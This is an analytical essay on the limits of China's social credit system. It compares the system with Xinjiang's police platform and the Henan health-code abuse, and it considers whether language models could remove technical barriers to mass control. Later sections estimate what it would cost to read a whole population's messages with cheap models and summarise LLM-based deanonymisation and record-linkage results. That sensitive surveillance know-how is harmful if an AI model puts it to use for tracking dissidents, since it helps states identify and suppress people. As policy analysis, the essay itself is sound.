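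An agency has practical reasons not to share its records. Other offices may find mistakes in them, or use them in a way that causes a scandal that the agency is blamed for. Tsai and colleagues put most weight on the fear of blame. They argue that local officials choose the parts of a central policy that carry the least risk of punishment from above. In City Z that meant rating businesses, which inspectors had done for years. Rating the public had no precedent, and the instructions were vague. An official in another city asked the researchers whether they, as scholars, could work out what "credit" meant and tell him.

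City Z gave every adult a score, though most residents Tsai and colleagues spoke to seemed not to know it. From 2018 the city rated 6.9 million people on 189 indicators, including education, income and court judgments. Everyone started with 550 points out of 1,000, and more than 99 per cent ended up between 650 and 749. The researchers found that the city had not yet handed out any rewards or penalties. They suspect that officials had "rigged" the system to satisfy their superiors.

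These scores suggest that fear of protest, as well as incompatible databases, helps explain why China has no national score. City Z had gathered information from several departments, attached it to identity numbers and calculated a total for each person. The scores were crude, and one official pointed out that a farmer who had never borrowed from a bank could not have a meaningful financial rating. But officials kept them secret because they feared the public's reaction. "Dividing the people into different levels will definitely cause protests," one said. In September 2020 Suzhou had launched a "civilisation code" for scoring its residents and withdrawn it after three days of public anger.

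This evidence is limited to one city, City Z, and a small sample of six officials. Tsai and colleagues think most cities on the east coast behave similarly, but they acknowledge that some local governments with stronger support from higher authorities may have gone further.

Local discretion also pushes the system towards more punishment than the central government intended. In April 2019 a labour official in Zhejiang province announced plans to use social credit against people who changed jobs too often. Chinese law gives workers the right to leave their jobs, and after an outcry the province dropped the idea without creating a blacklist. Some officials refused to share their data while others invented new offences, and both made the records harder to combine.

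### Jiangsu's 6.9 billion records

Jiangsu, the rich coastal province where Suining county scored its residents in 2010, is the province most likely to have overcome these obstacles. It began work on social credit in 2004, ten years before the national outline. It was the first province to connect its database to the national platform, and Knight describes its links between departments and cities as almost unmatched.

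By the end of 2020 the province's credit information centre had collected 6.9 billion records. About 81 per cent of them, or 5.6 billion, concerned individuals, and that number had grown 56-fold in five years. The database covered 3.73 million companies and nearly 64 million people, with an average of about 88 records per person.

The organisation behind this database was much less impressive. A steering group of senior provincial officials was supposed to settle disagreements between departments. It started with 24 member departments and planned to meet every six months. It later grew to 42 members, but met only three times between 2015 and 2020. A credit office did the daily work and called city officials together every quarter, but it lacked the steering group's seniority.

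The province also spent little at first. From 2009 to 2013 the annual budget for building the system was 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), which in 2010 was 0.002 per cent of provincial spending. The budget rose to 17 million yuan in 2014, and between 2016 and 2020 the province added more than 100 million yuan for 112 projects. Suzhou, the best-known city in the programme, spent about 40 million yuan over roughly the same years and had 13 full-time staff in its credit office. If the government had seen the system as its main instrument of political control, it would surely have spent more.

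Officials entered much of the data by hand, and often twice. Under a rule called "dual disclosure", an official who grants a permit or imposes a fine has to log the decision in the department's own system and again in the social credit network. By the end of 2021 the city of Wuxi had submitted more than two million entries this way, about 1.86 million for permits and only 160,000 for punishments.

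Wuxi's figures suggest that the larger database consists mostly of routine records, because most contacts between citizens and government are routine. MERICS came to a similar view after examining model cities across the country. Many of these cities claimed more than a billion records each, but MERICS estimated that even they produced at most one or two items per resident that had anything to do with credit. MERICS and Jiangsu's officials counted different things, but the gap between two items and 88 is too large to ignore. Officials who report their progress to superiors have a reason to count every record.

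A better test of the system is how often anyone used the records. Knight gives figures for 2015 to 2020, mostly from the provincial credit office.

| Use | Amount | Whose records |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk transfers to provincial departments and cities | 238 million records | Companies and other organisations |
| Requests from 13 financial institutions | 94 million records | Not specified |
| Searches by 11 provincial departments | 14.7 million searches | Not specified |
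| Credit reviews, for example before awarding contracts | 232,500 businesses | Businesses |
| Checks on applicants for government jobs and transfers | 828 people | Individuals |

Individuals account for four-fifths of the records, but almost all the uses that Knight can attribute to a particular group concern businesses. The exception is the vetting of 828 candidates for government posts. Some of the 14.7 million searches made over six years must also have concerned individuals, but even if all of them did, that would be fewer than one search for every four people on file.

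Despite these numbers, the records can do harm. A single search can lead to someone losing a job, and a later government could use a database that officials rarely consult today. The volume of records shows how much the state could look up, but it is a poor measure of what officials know, because nobody has read most of the entries and no program that Knight describes searches them for signs of disloyalty.

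Jiangsu nevertheless comes closer to data integration than City Z. Its finance, tax, housing, transport, employment, environment and civil affairs departments all have systems that draw on the shared records. Data also moves between levels of government, though mostly upwards. By the end of 2020 the province had sent 3.5 billion records to the national platform and received 191 million in return, about one for every 18 sent.

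The departments have coordinated their punishments more thoroughly than they have shared their files. In 2018 Jiangsu published a list of 167 penalties and 51 rewards that departments would apply on one another's behalf. The provincial high court listed 44 kinds of conduct that could lead to blacklisting but imposed no penalties on behalf of other departments. The water department listed no such conduct but offered 16 penalties for people and firms that others had blacklisted. A water official can withhold a subsidy from a firm on the court's blacklist without seeing the case file.

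### Limits from the centre

Chinese lawyers objected to joint punishment because it cut the link between an offence and its penalty. *From Datafication to Data State* (Cheung and Chen, 2021) describes an agreement that bars people who lied about being related to their spouse when they married from registering a firm for privileged treatment at customs. The lie has no bearing on whether the firm declares its imports honestly. Under other agreements, people who smoked on trains faced the same ban from high-speed rail as people who refused to pay court-ordered debts. MERICS found that one blacklist included both a company that had failed to pay a 600-yuan fine and firms that had defaulted on billion-yuan loans.

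The public was uneasy too. In a survey by a research centre of the newspaper *China Youth Daily*, 84 per cent of respondents said they were afraid of being put on a blacklist without knowing it.

In December 2020 the State Council responded by limiting what authorities could treat as "severely untrustworthy" conduct. The conduct now had to be a serious breach of the law and also fall into one of a few categories, such as endangering health and safety, disrupting the market or refusing military obligations. The State Council also told agencies to keep penalties in proportion to the offence. But it let local governments go on writing supplementary rules, which left them some discretion.

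A 2021 national catalogue then set out which data count as public credit information, and a companion list set out the permitted punishments. Provinces may add to them only through supplements. Knight reports that Jiangsu wrote this rule into its own regulations, which took effect in January 2022, and finished its supplementary data catalogue that December. The regulations also require every finding of untrustworthy conduct to rest on law and on a formal ruling or decision. Under such a requirement, Suining could not simply have invented a penalty for arguing with officials.

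Lawmakers also restricted automation in January 2021, when they revised the Administrative Penalties Law, which governs fines and similar sanctions by government agencies. MERICS reads Article 41 of the law as requiring a person to evaluate evidence collected by machines, and concludes that the authorities do not see automation as the way forward for social credit. The article matters at the start of the process, when an official decides whether a camera has recorded an offence. It does little to slow enforcement after a blacklisting, when the ticket system blocks sales without human review. Even at the first stage, an official with hundreds of camera images to check may approve them all.

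Policy continued in the same direction in March 2025, when the leadership issued a new guideline for the whole system. ChoZan's *China's Social Credit System in 2025*, a marketing firm's guide and not a strong source, says that the guideline aims to unify the scattered pilot projects, bans excessive collection of personal data and recommends making data "available but not visible". A bank could then ask whether an applicant had an unpaid tax penalty and receive an answer without seeing the tax file. Agencies might be less reluctant to share data if others could use it without holding copies. But an agency that receives only answers to set questions cannot search through a person's records for something suspicious.

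The national punishment list of March 2026 and the credit repair rules in force since April 2026 can both be read as restraints on cities, which may no longer invent their own penalties or refuse to clear a record. Both also make the records more useful. With a common list of penalties, every agency knows how to act on another agency's findings. A common repair procedure works only if the databases are consistent, because a repaired record has to be removed from all of them.

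### The law that has not passed

All these limits rest on policy documents, provincial regulations and scattered articles in other laws. China still has no general law on social credit. The national legislature put the subject on its agenda for 2018 to 2023, but as one of 108 items and not among the priorities. The NDRC held a meeting on drafting in November 2019, circulated a first version inside the government in December 2020 and published a draft for public comment in November 2022.

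The legislature does not appear to be in a hurry to pass a social credit law. The work plan of the standing committee that passes most of China's laws, as amended on 20 April (NPCSC, 2026), lists 15 bills already under review and 19 to take up for the first time this year. Social credit is in neither group, nor is it among the projects listed for further study. The committee can add bills during the year, but the headline of NPC Observer's *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026), a preview of the August session, names corruption, traffic, the legal profession, defence and agriculture, not social credit.

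A likely reason for the delay is that the 47 institutions would have to agree on what "credit" means, which they have so far avoided. A law would also fix that definition. Without one, the State Council can widen or narrow the system by issuing a new document, as it did in 2014 and 2020.

That freedom makes the legal limits the weakest of the three protections against dictatorship. The leaders who set these limits can remove them, and nobody in China can stop them. During the pandemic, 24 cities and districts in Jiangsu amended their credit rules within a month of the province's request. The province also added some criminal convictions to credit files, which until then had covered only administrative matters. The leaders cannot remove the technical and bureaucratic limits so quickly, because they never chose them and have been trying to get rid of them since 2014.

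### A "data state" in the making

Cheung and Chen see the same history as the early stage of something much more dangerous, which they call a "data state". Such a state can comprehensively monitor, evaluate and control its subjects by turning their lives into data, leaving them little room to defend their autonomy. They argue that China would probably become a data state if it fully combined the financial, regulatory and moral parts of social credit and connected them to its other data-driven programmes. They do not say that it had become one by 2021.

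They argue that the identity number already leads to a person's tax, insurance and household registration records, and that a national platform makes blacklists available to every authority. Once one agency labels somebody untrustworthy, the others accept the label without investigating, so punishment becomes partly automatic. Over time, officials deal more with the person's file than with the person. Citizens learn to keep their files in good order, for example by studying on a Communist Party training app. One such app, in a city in Shandong province, had more than 210,000 users by May 2020, and people with high scores could get cheaper bank loans.

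Cheung and Chen worry most about links to grid management, in which local governments divide neighbourhoods into small cells and assign staff to watch each one. Some cities already forwarded residents' credit records automatically to the agencies that police the grid. As of 2021, several richer provinces planned to use the combined data to warn of threats to social stability. This would take social credit well beyond debt and tax, towards detecting opponents, which durable control requires.

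They also doubt that better rules would help. A law could make punishments consistent and procedures fair, but the state alone would still define what counts as trustworthy. A law could even make matters worse, since officials would be less hesitant to use a system with a clear legal basis. Officials in City Z, for example, held back partly because nobody had told them what was allowed.

Cheung and Chen, who worked mainly from policies, legislation and press reports, credit the platforms with having "significantly bridged data silos". Trivium China's comparison and the interviews in City Z suggest that the platforms achieved less. A regulation may require every agency to upload its records and accept every other agency's findings, but the housing ministry's blacklist was still missing from the central database in 2020. The researchers who checked databases and spoke to officials are more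 reliable on the state of the system at the time.

Cheung and Chen have a stronger case about where social credit could go. The central government has narrowed the conduct that social credit covers and improved the quality of what remains, and both changes are visible in the catalogues. The narrowing has mattered more to ordinary residents so far, because cities have cut back their points systems and courts are blacklisting fewer debtors. But a standard format remains in place after the policy that produced it ends. If a future leadership added political conduct to the national catalogue, every province would receive the instruction in a format its databases could already handle.

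Such a leadership would still need the police to share their data. In City Z, the police withheld data from the census takers, who could do nothing for them in return. But after the coronavirus outbreak in 2020, local police forces added the names of people who had "spread rumours" online to the sharing platform. When one of these people applied for something at a government office, the clerk who typed in the name saw the bad record at once and could reject the application.

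## Where integration went further: Xinjiang policing and the pandemic health code

In City Z, the police kept their records off the shared platform, and the social credit office could do little about it. In Xinjiang, the north-western region where most of China's Uyghurs live, the police ran the platform themselves and required other bodies to supply data. During the pandemic, cities across the country also combined personal records quickly enough to decide each day who could enter a shop or board a train. The same state built all these systems within a few years of each other, so comparing them helps to show whether officials were unable to integrate data further or chose not to.

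### A police platform for a whole region

Since late 2016 the Chinese government has subjected Xinjiang's 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims to mass detention, political indoctrination and tight limits on movement, which it justifies as a campaign against terrorism. One of its main tools is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police system supplied by a subsidiary of a state-owned military contractor. The platform gathers data about residents and flags people for officials to investigate.

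Much of what outsiders know about the platform comes from Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The organisation obtained a copy of the mobile app that connects officials to the platform, and a Berlin security company reverse-engineered it. The researchers could read many of the menus, forms and sample messages in a version from November 2017. They could not log in or see the central database, so they learned much more about officials' tasks in the app than about the central system's calculations.

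The platform drew on cameras, some with facial recognition, and on devices that pick up the identifiers of nearby phones. It received records from police checkpoints and the entry systems of housing estates and schools. It also tracked household electricity use, visits to petrol stations and, apparently, parcel deliveries. Officials who visited homes entered details such as a person's blood type, bank account and religious practice. The national identity number linked all these records to one person, as it does in social credit.

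Much of the flagging followed simple if-then rules. Petrol stations in Urumqi, the regional capital, began checking drivers' identity cards in 2016, so the platform could compare a driver's identity number with that of the car's registered owner. If a woman filled up her brother's car, the numbers would differ and the platform would send an "investigative mission" to an official's phone. The official would question her, pick a reason for the mismatch from a menu, such as a borrowed or rented car, and record whether she seemed suspicious and whether the police should look further. Human Rights Watch could not tell whether the central system also used more advanced methods.

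Other rules concerned people whose phones had dropped off the network, who had stayed abroad "too long", or who used more electricity than normal. One menu listed 36 types of person who needed special attention, including those who had given up their smartphones, seldom used their front door, or collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm". The app also treated 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. A person could also come under investigation because a relative had a new phone number.

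When someone on a watch list passed a checkpoint, the app could show officers an instruction to collect information, hold the person for questioning or arrest them immediately. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim moved freely for a week after leaving a police detention centre, then set off an alarm as he entered a shopping mall. Police told him they updated the list every day and he should stay away from public places. Another man, who lived abroad, was visiting Xinjiang when officials found WhatsApp on his phone. He told them new phones came with the app where he lived. They asked for a receipt and his wife sent him one, but the authorities took him to a political education camp shortly afterwards.

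The platform's alerts also influenced detention decisions. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020), an analysis of a leaked list of detainees, concludes that the platform arbitrarily selected Turkic Muslims for possible detention. Officials were supposed to evaluate the people it selected, but this check was weak. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), an Australian Strategic Policy Institute study, reports that early versions of the platform wrongly classified some people as high risk and that police had orders to follow it without question.

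These rules came closer to detecting disloyalty than any city points table, because they covered private habits and relationships as well as recorded offences. But they could not show what anyone believed, since a person might stop using a smartphone out of fear, poverty or dislike. The authorities dealt with this uncertainty through mass detention. By estimates Human Rights Watch considers credible, the camps held up to one million people, or about one in 13 of the region's Turkic Muslims.

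A government that accepts so many wrongful detentions can use an inaccurate detector, but it needs room for everyone it detains and faces anger from those it has wronged. China's leaders accepted both problems for a minority they already distrusted. Detaining one in 13 people across the whole country would require holding more than 100 million.

### Two hundred thousand visitors

The platform created a great deal of work. Since 2014 the regional authorities have sent 200,000 officials from government agencies, state companies and public institutions to regularly visit and monitor residents. Some had to stay in Muslim families' homes. If all 200,000 were at work at once, there was one official for every 65 Turkic Muslims. Covering China's 1.4 billion people at that ratio would take more than 21 million officials. Human Rights Watch quotes one official who complained that colleagues' eyes were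 "tired and reddened" from keeping up with the platform. The organization doubts that the region could sustain the effort for long without more automation.

Supervisors also used the app to watch these officials. It scored them on the tasks they completed and logged their location when they submitted information. Failure could be dangerous, especially for officials from ethnic minorities, because the authorities also detained officials they considered disloyal during the campaign. An official who ignored an alert might be flagged in another, whereas City Z's departments could ignore the social credit office without much risk.

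Even this platform had gaps. When officials looked into a person whose phone or identity card had disappeared from the network, one of the answers they could choose was that the person had left Xinjiang. A platform with access to police systems elsewhere in China should already have had that information. Records were probably linked much better within the region than across its border.

Sania and colleagues conclude from the platform and their other cases that AI can serve authoritarian ends without being highly capable. They also list the Xinjiang platform among systems still expanding. The evidence supports their conclusion for a region where the state supplies enough officials and camps. It offers little basis for judging whether a government could do the same with far fewer people, as the durable-control scenario requires.

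### Three colours

The health code began in early 2020 to keep infected people apart from everyone else. Residents registered on their phones, and local authorities combined what they declared with records such as travel, test results and contact with known cases to assign each person a colour. Green let people move around, yellow generally meant a shorter isolation or further tests, and red meant quarantine. People showed the code, or scanned a poster with their phones, at the entrances to shops, offices and stations.

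A red code restricted people far more than a court blacklisting did. A blacklisted debtor can still take a slow train and buy groceries, but someone with a red code could not use public transport or enter public places. The restriction also took effect immediately, without a judgment or a written decision.

According to Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*, most cities had their own health code in addition to the national one. A traveller might therefore be green at home and red at the destination. This limited what any one city could do, although each could still keep out people who lived elsewhere.

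### The depositors of Henan

In April 2022 four small rural banks in Henan, a province in central China, closed their online services and stopped customers from withdrawing their savings. Customers from across the country planned to go to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money. In June some arrived with green codes. Luo (2022) reported in Fortune that the codes turned red when the customers scanned in at the main railway station.

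Investigators later counted 1,317 depositors with red codes that had nothing to do with infection. Of these, 446 had scanned a code after arriving in Henan. The other 871 had scanned a Zhengzhou code from home. Caixin's *Local Officials Punished for Abusing China’s Health Code System* (2022) reports that the purpose was to stop people from withdrawing their money from the banks. Red codes also kept those already in the city from protesting outside the local banking regulator.

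Feng Xianbin and Zhang Linlin made the decision. Feng ran the social governance department of the city's epidemic command centre and was also a senior official in the Party commission that oversees the police and courts. Zhang was Feng's deputy at the command centre. They asked two other officials and a manager at the city's data company to carry it out (China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* names all five). Nobody had to persuade the guards at the station or the other people who checked codes, because they saw only a colour and could not know that the reason for it was false.

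The restriction also affected people who were not depositors. One woman in Zhengzhou told Sixth Tone that the codes of four relatives on her household registration had turned red too. Another depositor lived in the coastal city of Qingdao and had only planned to travel. Her Zhengzhou code turned red first, and her Qingdao code did about a week later. The official findings did not explain how the five had obtained the banks' customer lists.

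After a national outcry, the city's discipline inspectors opened an investigation and announced the punishments within a week. They dismissed Feng from Party and government posts and demoted Zhang with a serious warning. The other three received demerits, one of them serious. These were administrative and Party penalties, not criminal ones. A lawyer told Sixth Tone that any legal liability would depend on further investigation.

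The inspectors said the five had broken the rules on changing codes and acted without authorisation. Their punishment may deter other city officials from doing the same on their own initiative, but it would not restrain a national leader who could authorise the change. In early July, about three weeks after the first cases, more depositors found that their codes had turned red. According to Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022), many said that their codes went green as soon as they called the city's hotline. A phone call would be an odd way to clear a real infection risk, but this does not prove that officials had targeted the depositors again.

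The codes did not prevent the much larger protests against lockdowns that November. Zhengzhou's officials had a list of bank customers, so they knew whom to stop before anyone travelled, but no list existed of the people who would join the lockdown protests. In December 2022 the central government abandoned its zero-Covid policy and ended code checks in most public places. The codes had governed daily life for almost three years, but they lost most of their use within days because the leaders who had required them no longer wanted them.

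### What the leaders supplied

Xinjiang's platform and the health codes used the same identity numbers and many of the same kinds of agency as social credit. They differed mainly in the support they got from the leadership, which treated both as urgent. Xinjiang had 200,000 visiting officials, while Jiangsu had spent relatively little on its credit database. The police in Xinjiang also had great legal freedom. Human Rights Watch judges that many, perhaps all, of the platform's practices broke Chinese law, but no court stopped them. The pandemic gave officials reasons to collect data that residents might otherwise have refused to give.

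In both Xinjiang policing and the health code, agencies handed over their data when pressure from above was strong enough, and officials acted on the combined data. Technology was therefore not the only thing that kept social credit records apart. Both systems also match the durable-control scenario better than social credit does. Xinjiang's platform recorded nearly everyone in the region, whether or not they had broken a rule, and its alerts could lead to indefinite detention. A few officials could use the health code to confine someone.

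However, both systems had an easier task than social credit. The health code only had to produce one of three colours, and officials everywhere agreed on what red meant. The platform only had to flag people for police to visit, and a false alarm had little consequence for the police. Social credit officials were trying to judge companies, debtors, doctors and drivers by standards that ministries disputed. The two cases show that China's leaders can force officials to combine records for one region or one purpose, but not whether they could do so for the whole country and every purpose, and sustain it for decades.

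### Facial recognition and unrest

Joining records is useful to a dictatorship only if it helps prevent opposition. The best quantitative evidence on this comes from *AI-tocracy*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023). They searched nearly three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 purchases from facial-recognition companies by police and other security bodies. They then compared these purchases with 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020, drawn from a database of news reports.

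Comparing protests in places with more and less police AI would be misleading because police buy more of it where there has been unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (a city and its surrounding area) rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of variation, purchases in the next quarter rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation. A place with a lot of police AI might therefore have more protests than average even if the AI helped prevent them.

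Beraja and colleagues got around this problem by using the weather. People are more likely to gather in some conditions than in others, and local police cannot control the weather. The researchers used 18 weather measurements, together with whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China that day, to predict when a place was at risk. They then asked whether the same risky conditions led to less unrest where the police had already bought more AI. In simplified form, their main estimate is:

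change in unrest = 0.92 × W − 0.23 × W × A

W is how much the conditions favour unrest and A is how much AI the local police have bought, both in standard deviations from the average. The formula leaves out a very small direct effect of A. With an average amount of AI, a one-point rise in W goes with a 0.92-point rise in unrest. With one standard deviation more AI, the rise is 0.69 points, about a quarter smaller. When police had bought high-resolution cameras along with the AI, the reduction was at least half. Cameras without AI made no clear difference.

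Police departments also hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is some of the first direct evidence that AI can reduce the number of people a government needs to control its population, though officers still have to make the arrests.

Unlike the weather, AI purchases were under the police's control, so places that bought more AI may have differed in other ways that also reduced unrest. Beraja and colleagues tested several such explanations and found no similar effect from AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies, or from a history of recent unrest. The main estimate is still imprecise, and two of its four versions are not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Only about a quarter of the recorded events were protests. The rest were public demands and threats, such as boycott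 threats, although the results were similar for each type.

The finding also concerns how places respond to a trigger, not how much unrest they have overall. In average conditions, places with more AI and cameras combined had more unrest, perhaps because police were buying equipment as trouble grew. This is compatible with the rise in recorded protests that Carrozza and colleagues describe. The evidence from Beraja and colleagues suggests that facial recognition makes it harder for unrest to break out, but they do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI. A government that has to suppress all opposition would need a much larger effect.

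### Language models in censorship and policing

Police can use facial recognition to find people and language models to analyze what they write. Ryan and colleagues studied how Chinese companies and agencies used newer AI between 2023 and 2025. They tested some models, but for policing and the courts they relied mainly on purchasing documents, official announcements and press reports. These sources are good evidence of what agencies buy and plan, but weaker evidence that the systems work, because a police department has reason to praise a new system it announces.

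Censorship is the most advanced of these uses. AI now does much of the censoring, scanning posts, pictures and video and deleting banned material within seconds. The law requires internet companies to censor their own platforms, so Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance have built tools to do this, which smaller companies can buy. Baidu's software screens content first and sorts doubtful items into queues for human reviewers, who judge satire, coded language and anything else that depends on context. Their decisions are used to train the model further.

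Companies were still advertising for these reviewers in 2025, which is fairly good evidence that the software cannot yet work without them. Ryan and colleagues expect further advances to reduce the need for them. The software is particularly weak in languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan, because companies have little commercial reason to build good models for them. The state is therefore paying for such models itself, and its stated aim is to monitor what people write and say in those languages.

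Tencent's moderation system also gives users risk scores based on their behaviour and increases the penalties for repeated violations. It can cover group chats at work. This is closer to the foreign idea of a social credit score than most of what cities have built, but it measures what people post and applies its penalties on communication platforms. Someone who never posts a political opinion gives it little to measure. In CIVICUS's interview *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026), Ryan argues that the state now uses AI to shape what people believe as well as to censor them.

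Street surveillance is at an earlier stage of using language models. Many Chinese cities have a "city brain", a platform that combines cameras, sensors and government data to manage traffic, rubbish and public order. The one in Pudong, a district of Shanghai, was already sharing more than 8,000 video channels with the police in 2019. In February 2025 Hangzhou announced that it had added DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, to its city brain. Police in Weiyuan, a county that Ryan and colleagues place in the poor province of Gansu, announced a system that uses the same model to analyse suspects' movements and vehicles. Ryan and colleagues think the main benefit so far is probably in handling large amounts of data and helping officials react quickly to events such as a traffic accident or the start of a protest.

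Prosecutors and judges also use language models. Shanghai's "206 System", which links data from police, prosecutors and courts, helps decide whether a suspect should be arrested or released before trial. Two academics with inside access found that it weighs more than 50 factors, including the suspect's job, assets and credit history. A credit record, of whatever kind, can therefore affect whether someone goes to jail for an unrelated offence. The defence receives the recommendation but cannot examine the data or method behind it.

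Officially, the AI only advises. But Shanghai's prosecutors also have a newer system, trained on more than 200,000 legal documents, that compares their decisions with its own recommendations. If it recommends prosecution, a prosecutor can go along with it without filling in an approval form, but one who wants to drop the case has to fill one in, explain why and send it to a senior official. The same applies when the system recommends prison and the prosecutor wants probation.

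## Whether capable AI would remove the technical limits

Social credit records stayed separate partly for technical reasons, such as missing uploads, incompatible formats and inconsistent definitions. A government that wanted durable control would also face the technical problems of reading the mass of ordinary speech and writing that officials never file, and using it to identify disloyal people. Language models can already do some of this work cheaply. They cannot obtain records that an agency refuses to share, which is a bureaucratic problem rather than a technical one.

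### Reading forms and messages

An ordinary database cannot search the records that some model cities uploaded as images, because it needs each fact in its own field. A language model can read these images and write out the name, identity number, offence and date in whatever layout the receiving agency uses. In September, the Chinese company DeepSeek (2026) released V4.1-Flash, a model that accepts images as well as text. Anyone can download it, so a city could run it on its own computers without sending residents' files to a company.

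Incompatible formats are no longer a serious obstacle to joining records, because converting them with a language model costs little. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's off-peak prices are $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.60 per million written. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. If each of Jiangsu's 6.9 billion credit records took 200 tokens to read and 50 to write out in a standard form, converting them all would cost about $410,000, a small fraction of what the province spent on credit projects between 2016 and 2020.

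Inconsistent definitions are harder to fix. Ningbo, for example, has unusually broad grounds for environmental blacklisting, so an official in another province could mistake a minor offender there for a serious polluter. A model can prevent this by reporting what the firm did, but only if the firm's file includes the official decision and not just the word "blacklisted".

Private messages are a much larger body of text. WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, carried 45 billion messages a day in 2018, according to Caixin Global (2019). Ge's *China's Internet Industry* gives the same total for nearly 1.1 billion users, or about 41 messages each a day. The estimate below applies that average to a city of one million people, assuming that each message takes 30 tokens, including the sender and time, and that the model writes a 100-token note on each resident every day.

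| Task | Calculation | Tokens a day | Off-peak cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the messages | 1 million × 41 × 30 | 1.23 billion | $185 |
| Write the notes | 1 million × 100 | 100 million | $60 |
| Total | | 1.33 billion | $245 |

Repeating the instructions for each resident would add only a few dollars, because DeepSeek charges very little for text its system has recently processed. If the model also used 1,000 reasoning tokens per resident, the bill would rise to about $850. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a stronger Chinese model, costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The basic task would cost about $3,500 a day with that model.

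Reading the messages of all 1.4 billion people in China would cost roughly $125 million a year at DeepSeek's price. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) cites a Taiwanese defence institute's estimate that China spent 1,331.7 billion yuan, about $198.5 billion, on "stability maintenance" in 2019. Reading the messages would add less than 0.1 per cent to that spending, or less than 1 per cent if people now send ten times as much text as the $125 million figure assumes.

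The estimate treats every message as text, but in 2017 WeChat users sent 6.1 billion voice messages a day, about one message in six (He Wei 2017, *WeChat users send 38 billion messages daily*). Software would have to transcribe these first, including those in local dialects. WeChat also carried 410 million calls a day in 2018, and someone would have to record those before a model could process them. Tencent would have to provide all this material, and in January 2018 it denied using customers' chats for big-data analysis.

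A low price does not show that a model is accurate. Copying an identity number from a printed form is much easier than judging whether a joke between friends is hostile to the Party. Law describes a case from September 2025, after microphones caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. A WeChat user sent a colleague a joke about "immortality", and the colleague never received it. A filter that looks for one phrase can block such a message without interpreting it. To know how far to trust a model's notes, a government would have to check them against the judgements of human reviewers, separately for each dialect and kind of text.

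### Matching records to people

Chinese agencies seldom need AI to match their own files, because they can match them by identity number. Matching is difficult when a record lacks that number, as with a village ledger, a booking made with a foreign passport, or an anonymous account.

The standard statistical method dates from 1969. It compares two records field by field and treats each agreement as evidence that they belong to the same person. How strong the evidence is depends on a ratio:

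chance that the field agrees if the records belong to one person ÷ chance that it agrees if they belong to two

Suppose a clinic in a city of one million wants to find a patient in the population register. The odds that any one entry is hers start at one in a million. If the date of birth agrees in 95 per cent of pairs of records that belong to the same person, and in one in 20,000 pairs that don't, a matching birth date multiplies the odds by 19,000. A matching sex roughly doubles them. If the name agrees in 90 per cent of pairs that belong to the same person, and one resident in 10,000 shares her name, a matching name multiplies the odds by another 9,000, bringing them to about 340 to 1 in favour.

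The method fails when the clinic has written the patient's name in Latin letters and the register has it in Chinese characters. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) explains that software comparing spellings counts this as a disagreement, just as it does when someone abbreviates a name or types it in the wrong field. In the example, the odds would drop to about 1 in 260, and the clinic would reject the right entry.

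Language models can recognise two spellings of the same name. Until recently, accurate matching software needed people to label thousands of example pairs. *EnsembleLink* (Dasanaike, 2026) presents a method that needs no labels and performs at least as well as methods that do. It runs open models on an ordinary local computer and usually finishes in minutes. The tests covered people, cities, organisations, political parties and bibliographies. Government files may be messier, but an agency that has them could now try this without a large research staff.

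Anonymous accounts are harder to match because they may share no fields with an official record. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could identify people from what they write. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. After removing names and links, they gave AI agents a summary of each person's posts and access to the web. The agents identified 226 people (67 per cent) correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for the rest. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

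In a larger test, Lermen and colleagues tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts in a pool of about 89,000. When they set the system to guess only if it was very confident, so that 99 per cent of its guesses were right, it found 45 per cent of the matches, compared with 0.1 per cent for an older method. A larger pool gave people only modest protection. With 90 per cent of guesses right, the system found 68 per cent of matches among 1,000 candidates and 55 per cent among 89,000. They project about 45 per cent for a pool of one million, the size of a city.

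These results probably overstate the danger to people who try to hide their identity. The users in both tests had published the link themselves, so few can have been trying to hide, and in the larger test every person had a match in the pool. People who wrote little were also much harder to find. In a third test, on film discussions, the system found 3 per cent of those who had mentioned only one film in both sets of posts, and 48 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

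Chinese law requires platforms to verify who their users are, so police in China can ask the company who owns an account, which is easier than deanonymising it. Deanonymisation would be more useful against Chinese people who write on foreign sites, whose owners would refuse to identify them. Until now, tracing one account took hours of work, which protected dissidents on these sites unless the police considered them important. A search now costs a few dollars, so the police no longer have to choose whom to trace.

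### The models China can use

Lermen and colleagues used American models for the hardest steps, but Chinese agencies can download models that are nearly as good. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares downloadable models with the best models that companies sell only as a service, by finding when a commercial model first reached each downloadable model's score on an index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026 the best downloadable model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a commercial model had reached its score 93 days earlier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses a different index and finds an average gap of four months since January 2026.

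Both figures compare public releases, and companies on either side may have stronger unreleased models. But a gap of a few months hardly matters for surveillance. A government that hopes to rule for decades can wait that long, and it does not need the best model to read forms or match names. The deanonymisation study came out in February 2026, so by the middle of the year China's downloadable models had probably caught up with the models it used.

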